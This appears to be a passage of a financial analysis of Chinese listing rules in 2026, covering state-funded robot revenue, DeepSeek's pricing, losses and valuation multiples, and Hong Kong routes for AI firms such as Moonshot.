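The curb also leaves local officials in an awkward position, as Tan (2026) points out in *China's robot boom hits an unexpected speed bump*. Beijing has made robots that can perceive and act in the physical world a national priority, and many local governments have invested in them. A listing is one of the main ways for a local government to recover its investment, so those governments now have to wait for their money.

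### How local government money becomes revenue

Much of the concern is about data-collection centres, where people guide robots through tasks and record the movements to train the AI that controls later robots. Reuters quoted a source close to humanoid-robot investors as saying that a local government may supply 80% to 90% of the initial investment in such a centre, or in a joint venture with a robot company. The centre then buys robots, and the robot company records the sale as revenue.

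Each yuan of that revenue can add many yuan to the robot company's valuation, because private investors often value fast-growing companies at a multiple of their revenue. The sales also count towards the minimum revenue that most STAR Market routes require. If the company has also invested in the centre, some of its own money comes back to it as revenue.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A robot company and a local government set up a joint venture with 400 million yuan, of which the government contributes 340 million (85%) and the company 60 million. The venture spends 325 million yuan on the company's robots. The company sells another 175 million yuan of robots to independent customers, and its investors value it at 30 times revenue.

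| Invented robot company | With sales to the venture | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | 500 million yuan | 175 million yuan |
| Valuation at 30 times revenue | 15 billion yuan | 5.25 billion yuan |
| Revenue-alone route (300 million yuan) | Passes | Fails |
| Revenue-and-research route (200 million yuan) | Passes on revenue | Fails |

Removing the venture's purchases cuts the valuation by 65% and rules out two listing routes. The company invested 60 million yuan and has since sold 325 million yuan of robots, and the local government has paid most of the difference.

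Reuters' source estimated that valuations at some robot companies could fall by 60% to 70% without revenue from data-collection centres. If investors kept using the same multiple of revenue, this would imply that the centres provide 60% to 70% of these companies' revenue. The real share could be lower, because investors would probably also lower the multiple after seeing weak independent demand. For example, if the invented company lost the half of its revenue that came from the venture and its multiple dropped from 30 to 21, its valuation would fall by 65%.

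This is one unnamed person's estimate about some companies, so it is a poor guide to the whole sector. Leo Wang, a venture capitalist at Qianchuang Capital, told Reuters that some privately held robotics projects had already lost 30% to 50% of their value. He also described founders who attracted dozens of possible investors within weeks and refused the usual checks. Investors who skipped those checks may not know how much of a company's revenue came from state-funded centres.

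### What a reviewer would ask

When a company sells to a state-owned buyer, the exchange's reviewer has to find out whether the buyer wanted the product for its own use and whether it would have bought it without special funding. The reviewer cannot exclude all such sales from revenue, because state-owned companies make up a large part of China's economy and some are ordinary customers, such as a power company that buys inspection robots to save money.

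The reviewer would therefore check where the customer's money comes from. If a centre has no income of its own and a local government pays for its robots, the sale depends on that government's budget. It also matters who uses the data. If the centre gives most of its recordings to the company that sold it the robots, the government has in effect bought research equipment for that company.

Repeat orders are harder to arrange than first orders. A centre may buy 200 robots when it opens and none for the next three years. In *Why China's tech firms could be in for a rude IPO surprise*, Yan (2026) warned in June that a single big contract would not persuade public-market investors. A reviewer would want to see how many of last year's customers bought again, and whether they spent more.

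A company normally records revenue when it delivers the goods, even if the customer pays a year later. A reviewer would therefore also compare reported sales with the cash received and check whether customers paid their outstanding bills after the accounts closed. Large unpaid bills owed by newly created ventures would be a bad sign.

The reviewer would also look for related parties, such as a joint venture part-owned by the supplier or a buyer run by one of its directors. Sales to a related party can be genuine, but the company can influence both sides of the deal, so it has to disclose these sales and show that the prices were fair. In September, Shao Tianlan, chief executive of the industrial-robotics company Mech-Mind, accused some highly valued robot companies of relying on data-collection centres and related-party deals. Shao also raised questions about leasing firms, which can buy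 robots to rent out before anyone knows how many customers will want them.

Shao's company had listed on 1 September and competes for investors with those he criticised. Gasgoo notes that no regulator has publicly endorsed his allegations. His allegations are consistent with what Reuters' source said about data-collection centres, but he and the source both work close to the same industry and could have heard the same stories.

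There is a good case for counting at least some public purchases as real demand. The US government bought almost every integrated circuit made in 1962 and 1963, largely for missiles and the Apollo programme. Those orders helped manufacturers lower their costs, and by 1968 private customers were buying more than half of the circuits made. Public orders could help robot makers in the same way. Robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to train on, so someone has to pay to collect the data. Private companies may spend too little on this if their competitors can benefit from it.

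China's electric-vehicle industry provides evidence for both sides. Shenzhen electrified its whole public bus fleet by the end of 2017, which gave the local manufacturer BYD a large early customer. But in 2016 the finance ministry found that five companies had improperly claimed about 1 billion yuan in electric-vehicle subsidies. Early government orders are a useful sign of future demand only if other customers follow. For a robot maker, the best evidence of that would be a steady rise in private buyers' share of sales over several years.

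### Whether the scrutiny has reached AI developers

Cryptopolitan claims that regulators are also questioning AI companies, but the original reports concern only robot makers. The claim may come from a loose use of terms, because Chinese officials call robotics "embodied intelligence" and Shao's accusation was about "embodied-AI" companies, which a summary could easily shorten to "AI companies".

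The CSRC could still ask model developers the same questions. On 27 November, securities regulators promised to keep out companies with inflated results, whatever technology they work on. Reviewers also routinely ask applicants about large customers and unpaid bills. If they asked a robot maker who its customers were, they would probably ask DeepSeek too.

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, and MiniMax show how much AI companies' reliance on state-backed customers can vary. Before their Hong Kong listings, The Information described both as unprofitable and still looking for sustainable revenue. It also noted that they had depended mostly on venture capital, which US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI had made scarcer. A single figure for either company's sales to state-backed customers is hard to find, but their prospectuses explain how they made money.

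Z.ai looked the more exposed because about 85% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 came from on-premise deployment, or installing models on a customer's own computers. Government agencies and state-owned companies often prefer this because it keeps their data on site. Private banks and manufacturers buy it for the same reason, so on-premise sales to state-backed customers were at most 85% of revenue and may have been less.

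In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax got more than 70% of its revenue from outside mainland China. Most of its revenue came from consumer products such as its Talkie chatbot app and Hailuo video generator. Therefore, Chinese state-backed customers could have supplied only a small part of its revenue.

Both companies have since grown so much that these proportions are probably out of date. Z.ai has announced annualised revenue of $1.8 billion, according to 张, in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. That is roughly 40 times its 2024 revenue. Much of the new revenue probably comes from online access to its models, since a company could hardly grow that fast by installing software for one customer at a time. MiniMax's annualised revenue rose from $150 million in February to $800 million in August.

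State support can also reach an AI developer through private customers. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 300 million yuan of vouchers to help companies pay to use AI models. A start-up that pays with these vouchers might buy less once they run out, and a reviewer who checked only customers' names would miss that risk. Nobody has reported how much of any developer's revenue comes from vouchers, and 300 million yuan is small beside the annualised figures above.

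### DeepSeek's revenue after the August price rises

DeepSeek's annualised revenue reached $1 billion by late September, up from the $400 million to $500 million reported in July, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Liang gave investors the new figure at a meeting where participants had to accept strict confidentiality terms.

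At that rate DeepSeek earns about 560 million yuan a month, more than the 475 million it reportedly earned in the first seven months of the year combined. DeepSeek's sharp price increase on 17 August helps explain the difference. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) gives the new prices for V4-Flash, at the time the smaller of DeepSeek's two main models, and the size of the increases. The old prices below are calculated from those increases.

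| V4-Flash, yuan per million tokens | Before 17 August | New off-peak price | New peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the system has already stored | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| New input | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Output | 2 | 4.5 | 9 |

The price of output more than doubled off-peak and rose to 4.5 times its previous level at peak. The larger V4-Pro's price rose by about as much, from $0.87 per million output tokens to $1.98 off-peak and $3.96 at peak, according to 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. Channel Insider puts the full range of increases at about 57% to more than 1,100%, depending on the model, token type and time of day.

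Higher prices alone could therefore explain the doubling of annualised revenue, even if customers used DeepSeek's models no more than before. Liang told investors that the company had not lost customers, but customers can stay and still use the models less or move their work to cheaper hours. The press reported his remark second-hand, and he made it at a meeting while he was raising money. An auditor could easily check it against DeepSeek's billing records.

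DeepSeek reversed part of the price increase within a month. V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September, cost about 60% less than the previous Flash model, according to *DeepSeek被曝冲刺5000亿元估值！年化营收达67亿* (江, 2026). The cut probably applied mainly to input, since Yicai reported September output prices only about 11% lower than August's. Agents process long instructions and documents again at every step, so cheaper input would still considerably reduce the cost of running them.

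If DeepSeek based the $1 billion figure on the weeks between 17 August and 10 September, it multiplied a month's revenue at its highest prices by twelve. But it had the most-used model on OpenRouter in late November, and heavier use may have made up for the lower prices. The full-year accounts should show whether it did.

Even then, the price was low by international standards. In August the Chinese developer Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 5, according to the Wallstreetcn article that gave the V4-Pro prices. DeepSeek could raise prices again and remain cheap, though competitors that host its open-weight models limit how much it can charge.

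Liang also told investors that increasing revenue was not a priority. More than 70% of DeepSeek's computing goes to training new models, and paying customers and the free chatbot share the rest. The company is therefore giving up some sales it could probably make now. It has tested smaller models on gaming graphics cards. This setup could handle many everyday requests and leave the better chips for training.

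### Losses and the cost of computing

DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, after losing 935 million in all of 2025. Its average monthly loss rose by almost a third, from about 78 million yuan to 102 million. Wallstreetcn's August article calls the 2026 loss narrower, but it compares seven months with twelve. Relative to revenue, the loss did shrink, from about 20 yuan for every yuan of revenue in 2025 to 1.5 yuan in the first seven months of 2026.

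DeepSeek has a high gross margin on its application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses its models. It kept 82.9% of API revenue after paying the direct costs, so the losses do not come from selling API access. The gross margin for the whole company was 44.6%, according to 智东西. Nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from the API, so the gap probably reflects the roughly 180 million yuan spent on running the free chatbot, which has no advertising.

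Spending on computing will probably add to DeepSeek's expenses in later accounts. The company spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, compared with about 1.2 billion in all of 2025. Part of the money went on renting servers and part on buying chips, and 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) cautions that the total can't be used to calculate DeepSeek's loss. A company spreads the cost of chips over the years it expects to use them. If DeepSeek bought equipment worth 8 billion yuan and spread the cost over five years, the purchase would add 1.6 billion yuan to each year's expenses.

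Shrinking losses were one factor that could help a humanoid-robot company win CSRC approval. DeepSeek might report smaller losses for 2026 if revenue stayed near the September level, but the cost of the new chips could cancel out the improvement. Its claim to genuine innovation is much stronger.

### Who pays DeepSeek

DeepSeek has not published a list of customers or said how much of its revenue comes from the state. The reports describe developers around the world who want cheap models, particularly for agents. This suggests that state-backed customers matter much less to DeepSeek than to a company selling hundreds of robots to one data-collection centre.

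Chinese government offices use DeepSeek's models, which many local governments installed in early 2025 after R1 became famous. Because the models are open-weight, these governments did not need to pay DeepSeek, and the money went to the cloud companies and installers they hired. Estimating DeepSeek's income from the state by surveying official use would therefore greatly overstate it.

DeepSeek should also have little trouble collecting payment. Developers normally add money to an account before they use the API, and DeepSeek deducts the cost of each request. Large customers may have negotiated different terms, but a business paid this way would be unlikely to build up the unpaid bills that raise doubts about robot sales.

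Repeat business is less certain. Customers come back every day, but many have no long-term contract and can switch to another model by changing a few lines of code. Services such as OpenRouter make switching even easier. If a competitor released a better model at the same price, DeepSeek could lose revenue within weeks. If Liang's account is right, customers stayed after the August price increases, which is the best sign that they value the service.

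Reviewers will need to look more closely at related parties. High-Flyer is one, and any payments it makes for DeepSeek's models would need separate disclosure. Chinese exchanges generally treat a shareholder with 5% or more as a related party. Tencent, with an indirect stake of about 4%, would probably fall below that threshold, but reviewers can look past it when a deal seems to serve both sides. Tencent uses AI models in many of its products, so reviewers would want to know how much it buys from DeepSeek.

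The state-backed investors China Mobile and the national AI fund paid for shares in DeepSeek. Their money is capital, not revenue, so it could not help DeepSeek meet a revenue test. A problem would arise only if an investor also agreed to buy services it didn't need, because DeepSeek would then effectively be counting part of the investment as sales. Nobody has reported such an agreement.

State-backed sales would have to be very large to stop DeepSeek from qualifying. It could lose 36% of its January to July revenue and still have more than the 300 million yuan required to qualify on revenue alone. If it earned 560 million yuan a month from September to December, it could lose almost 90% of the year's revenue and still qualify. Even if it fell short, the fifth listing standard would remain open to it.

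### What investors are paying for each yuan of revenue

DeepSeek sought a valuation of 500 billion yuan, or about $74 billion, excluding the second round's money. That is 148 times annualised revenue of $500 million, the top of the July range, and 74 times the September figure of $1 billion. The table also uses the post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan, about $90 billion, derived from the company registry.

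| Company | Valuation | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, July revenue | $74 billion | $500 million, annualised | 148 |
| DeepSeek, September revenue | $74 billion | $1 billion, annualised | 74 |
| DeepSeek after the second round | $90 billion | $1 billion, annualised | 90 |
| DeepSeek, first seven months scaled to a year | 605.5 billion yuan | 814 million yuan | 740 |
| Unitree at its opening price | 444.9 billion yuan | 1.708 billion yuan in 2025 | 260 |
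| Unitree on 10 September | 202.4 billion yuan | 1.708 billion yuan in 2025 | 119 |
| Anthropic | Up to $2 trillion | Over $65 billion, annualised | About 31 |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 trillion | $40 billion, annualised | 25 |

Channel Insider reported the valuations for Anthropic and OpenAI as possible in an IPO, but the companies may not get them, and their revenue figures are from August. Even so, investors are paying at least twice as much for each dollar of DeepSeek's revenue. For its current valuation to be 30 times revenue, DeepSeek would need about $3 billion of annual revenue, three times the September rate.

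DeepSeek's post-money valuation includes about 105 billion yuan in cash that investors had only just put in. That money has value whatever happens to sales, so a multiple of 74 is a fairer measure of the business than 90. The multiple of 740 is the least useful because it leaves out the summer's price increases and growth, but it does show how much of the valuation depends on a few recent months that no auditor has yet examined in public.

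Some investors told the business magazine Caijing that a model developer's valuation cannot be fully explained by current cash flow and depends more on what its future models can do and on its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence, 凤凰网科技 reported. If they are right, removing a few state-backed customers would hardly change DeepSeek's valuation. The shares would also be very hard to price, because two sensible buyers could give estimates of that chance that differ by a factor of ten.

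The CSRC may find this harder to accept than private investors do. Unitree's fall helped persuade the regulator to curb a whole sector, even though Unitree had audited accounts and a profit. If DeepSeek listed at 90 times annualised revenue and its shares rose 169% on the first day, the average for November's new listings, it would trade at about 240 times, close to Unitree's multiple at its opening price. Very large offerings usually rise less because more shares are available, but many more people would also have heard of DeepSeek.

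## Hong Kong and the Shanghai corruption inquiry

If mainland listings stay slow, DeepSeek could sell its shares in Hong Kong instead, as Z.ai and MiniMax did in January. It would still need approval from the CSRC, which has approved Hong Kong listings more slowly since September. In late November other AI companies ran into two more obstacles there, a restriction on companies with foreign parents and a corruption inquiry into Shanghai's Communist Party chief, but neither applies directly to DeepSeek.

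### Why AI companies have listed in Hong Kong

Hong Kong suits start-ups with foreign venture capital because their backers can sell shares for a freely convertible currency. It also has no tutoring period, and since 2023 it has had a listing route for technology companies with little or no revenue. Z.ai began tutoring for a mainland listing in April 2025 but switched to Hong Kong and was trading there by January 2026.

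A Chinese company can list in Hong Kong in two forms. Z.ai sold H shares, which are shares in a company registered in mainland China. MiniMax used a red-chip structure, in which a parent company registered abroad sells the shares and controls the business in China. MiniMax's parent is registered in the Cayman Islands. A red-chip parent may own the Chinese business outright or control it only through contracts. Companies use the contract arrangement, called a variable interest entity (VIE), because Chinese law limits foreign ownership in fields such as internet services.

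Both forms now need clearance from Beijing. Until March 2023, a company with an overseas parent could list abroad without the CSRC's approval. Under the rules that took effect that month, a company must file with the CSRC within three working days of applying in Hong Kong. The CSRC has 20 working days to decide once the documents are complete, not counting time the company spends answering its questions. The Hong Kong exchange will not hold its hearing until the CSRC has finished, so a company that the CSRC keeps questioning cannot list in either market.

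### The restriction on red-chip companies

On 21 November Reuters reported that the CSRC had told law firms it would not approve red-chip companies' plans to list outside the mainland. According to the full text, in AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026), the restriction covers only companies set up after the 2023 rules came in, and they can still list abroad if they first move their registration to China. It does not cover older red-chip companies such as MiniMax, founded in 2021, though the CSRC can still ask them to justify their structure.

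The guidance was confidential, Reuters' sources were anonymous and the CSRC did not immediately comment. But the report fits what the CSRC had already said and done. It told Reuters in March that it was examining whether red-chip structures were necessary, particularly those formed after March 2023. One of Reuters' sources said that some companies kept applying without changing their structure, and that most failed to persuade the regulator that they needed a red-chip structure.

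Reuters counted six approvals for red-chip companies in 2026, compared with 50 in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the law firm Han Kun's finding, in the same article, that a fifth of 131 approved listings, or about 26, involved offshore holdings, not all of them red chips. Even if the true 2025 number was only 20, approvals have fallen by more than two-thirds. VIEs had almost disappeared earlier, making up 28 of the 470 filings between the start of the new rules and mid-April 2026, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026).

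DeepSeek, founded in July 2023, is young enough for the restriction, but it does not have the corporate structure that the restriction covers. The company that raised money this year is registered in Hangzhou, and its investors hold their shares directly or through Hangzhou partnerships. Nobody has reported a foreign parent. The restriction also applies only to listings outside the mainland, so it does not affect an application in Shanghai. If DeepSeek chose Hong Kong, it could sell H shares after the same conversion to a joint-stock company that it needs for Shanghai.

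### The inquiry into Chen Jining

On 24 November China's anti-corruption watchdog said it was investigating Chen Jining, the party chief of Shanghai, for "suspected severe violations of discipline and law". Chen, 62, is a member of the Politburo and a former president of Tsinghua University, and many people expected him to contend for a place on the party's top body next year. He had made AI central to Shanghai's economic strategy. Local investors called him "the headmaster" because he promoted start-ups founded by Tsinghua graduates.

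Reuters reported on 4 December that StepFun, which develops AI models, and Infinigence, which supplies computing power to AI developers, had suspended plans to list in Hong Kong shortly after the announcement. The report, summarised in *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026), cites two people familiar with the matter. Government records show that both companies received support from Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, a city investment company.

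Two people also told Reuters that the securities regulator was reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including those of the $2.2 billion Shanghai Future Industries Fund. Reuters had not established wrongdoing by the companies it named. StepFun, Infinigence, the CSRC and the anti-corruption watchdog did not respond to requests for comment.

It is unclear whether officials told the companies to stop or the companies decided for themselves. The 2023 rules bar a company from listing overseas while it is under investigation for a suspected crime or serious breach of the law, but not because a politician who supported it is under investigation. StepFun had converted its main Shanghai company to joint-stock form on 3 April and was aiming to list by the end of the year, according to Caixin. It was probably going to miss that target anyway, since the CSRC had been slowing approvals for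 months. Bloomberg reported in October that Infinigence had filed confidentially for a listing in the first half of 2027, although Reuters could not verify this.

### How official backing helps and then hurts

One person told Reuters that nearly every AI company in Shanghai had sought Chen's support, either for introductions to investors or for a chance to show its technology at industry events. Such support can speed up a listing. When a city fund invests in a company, private investors see that officials want it to succeed and become more willing to invest too. The company can then reach the size an exchange requires sooner. State shareholders may also reassure the CSRC about who controls the company.

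In August the Financial Times reported that Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was bringing in state-backed investors in the hope of winning approval to list in Hong Kong (cited in 杨, 2026, *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*). When Hong Kong's government investment company took a stake in StepFun in May, 鉅亨網 called the investment a strong endorsement of StepFun's listing plans.

State money also caused difficulties for StepFun well before the inquiry. Caixin explains that state shareholders need extra approvals to invest through a foreign parent, and that regulators ask why a company with so much domestic capital needs one. StepFun therefore had more reason than most companies to give up its offshore structure.

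A company suffers more harm when its patron falls from power. Investigators may ask why a city fund chose the company and how it set the price. Until they finish, officials have reason to delay approving the company's next step, even if it did nothing wrong, because approving it would put them at personal risk. A company that relied on the patron's introductions may also struggle to replace them. The delays may be short, as two of Reuters' sources expected some to ease once Shanghai had a new party chief. They also said the inquiry did not affect every technology company in the city.

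### Whether the inquiry reaches DeepSeek

DeepSeek is based in Zhejiang, which has its own party leadership. The company would list in Shanghai, but the CSRC, not the city government, oversees the exchange, so Shanghai's party chief would not ordinarily make any decision about the listing.

Nobody has reported a link between DeepSeek and the investments under review. DeepSeek and StepFun share investors, including Tencent, but Tencent has backed many of China's AI developers, so its investment in both companies is weak evidence of a link. The national AI fund's management company is registered in Shanghai, but most of the fund's money comes from a national chip fund, and nobody has reported that the AI fund is under review. An indirect link is still possible because DeepSeek's partnerships include many funds whose backers are not public.

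DeepSeek also depended much less on local patronage than the Shanghai companies did, because High-Flyer funded it until it was famous enough to choose its investors. Its political support seems to come from national leaders. Liang attended a meeting with China's premier in January 2025 and one with Xi Jinping the following month. That support could also become a liability if national politics changed, but the inquiry into Chen is not evidence that this has happened.

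The inquiry is more likely to affect DeepSeek by slowing listings in general. Analysts told Reuters that the inquiry would probably worsen approval delays for technology listings. The CSRC is conducting the review, so some of its officials may have less time for new applications and more reason to check state investors carefully. But DeepSeek is unlikely to be able to apply before spring 2027, and the review may be over by then.

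### Moonshot's route to Hong Kong

Moonshot is the best test of whether a large AI developer can still list in Hong Kong. It began at about the same time as DeepSeek and also publishes its models' weights, but it raised its money through a Cayman Islands company and has spent much of the year undoing that arrangement.

By April Moonshot had raised more than $2.2 billion offshore from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. Unwinding the structure meant renegotiating these investors' rights to sell their shares and moving staff share options, which Caixin estimated would take six to 12 months, plus reviews. Moonshot first asked the CSRC for a waiver, according to TNW's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. When a waiver looked unlikely, Moonshot told shareholders in May that it would dismantle the structure, as CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate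 structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) also reported.

Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO in September, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost. The filing came about four months after the notice to shareholders, so the restructuring either went unusually fast or was unfinished. The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* (2026) put the planned size at about $3 billion and the expected date in the fourth quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027.

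By early October, Moonshot was no longer aiming to list in the fourth quarter. The Chinese business outlet 红星资本局 reported that the company had finished its last private round at a valuation of about $50 billion, up from $10 billion at the start of the year, and was aiming for the first quarter of 2027. Moonshot planned to begin preliminary talks with investors that month at the earliest, and the outlet's sources warned that the date could change. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) gave the same valuation and target. These reports predate the red-chip guidance and the inquiry into Chen. The guidance should not stop Moonshot if it has finished moving its registration to China, but the slower approvals could easily push the listing past March.

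Moonshot may also have considered Shanghai. The South China Morning Post reported in September that the company wanted to list in Hong Kong first and on the STAR Market later. Moonshot needed cash and was worried about Hong Kong's crowded queue, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*. An insider told STAR Market Daily that the report was untrue, but the only source here for the denial is an AI-generated brief on the technology site DoNews. According to the brief, Moonshot was not preparing an IPO at all, but reports of its confidential filing contradict this.

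### Whether DeepSeek could go there instead

DeepSeek would have an easier start than Moonshot because it has no foreign parent to unwind. The table compares the two routes for a company of its size.

| | Shanghai's STAR Market | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CSRC's role | Registers the offering | Must clear the listing before the exchange's hearing |
| Tutoring | At least three months in principle | None |
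| Minimum for the public | 10% of the company, in new shares | About 10% in public hands, which can include existing independent shareholders |
| Companies waiting | 396 across the mainland in early November | Nearly 600 at the end of October |
| Money raised in 2026 | 215.7 billion yuan by the end of November | HK$404 billion (about $52 billion) by the end of October |

The rule on public shareholders lets some companies make a smaller offering in Hong Kong. Moonshot's $3 billion offering would be about 6% of the company after the sale. If DeepSeek, worth about $90 billion, sold the same proportion, it would raise about $5.4 billion, compared with roughly $10 billion at the Shanghai minimum. But Liang controls the partnerships that hold most outside investors' shares, so the Hong Kong exchange would probably not count those shares as publicly held. DeepSeek might then need to sell nearly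 10% there too, unless it changed the partnerships or obtained a waiver.

A $10 billion offering would equal about a fifth of what Hong Kong raised in ten months, but almost a third of what the mainland raised in eleven months. Hong Kong has handled large technology deals this year, and in July the optical-equipment maker Zhongji Innolight was planning to raise $8 billion there. The market has since weakened. TMTPost reported that the drug developer 和美药业 called off its listing just before its planned debut on 9 November and refunded investors, although four large mainland fund managers had agreed to buy shares. The company had sought at most HK$1.04 billion, less than a seventieth of what DeepSeek might need.

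At the 2025 rate of 131 approvals a year, the CSRC would need more than four years to clear the queue of nearly 600 applicants, although some are not mainland companies and others will let their applications lapse. AsiaOne also reports that the CSRC has been slow to approve listings by AI companies, chipmakers and robot makers after a market frenzy. This is the clearest sign so far that its caution extends to AI, but the concern there is overheated prices, not revenue from state-backed customers.

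One reason for the CSRC to be more lenient about Hong Kong is that shares sold there take less money out of the mainland market. But in DeepSeek's case, officials may care more about who owns the shares. According to 鉅亨網, Bloomberg reported in April that regulators had told several private technology companies to refuse American investment unless they had explicit government approval. A private company can pick its investors, as Liang has done, but once its shares trade in Hong Kong, almost anyone can buy them.

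Hong Kong is a workable fallback only if the CSRC wants DeepSeek to list but does not want so many new shares sold in Shanghai. If the regulator has doubts about the company itself, moving the listing will not help. Hong Kong would be more useful after a Shanghai IPO, because a company already listed on the mainland can meet Hong Kong's public-shareholding rule with about HK$3 billion of H shares, a small fraction of what a first listing would require.
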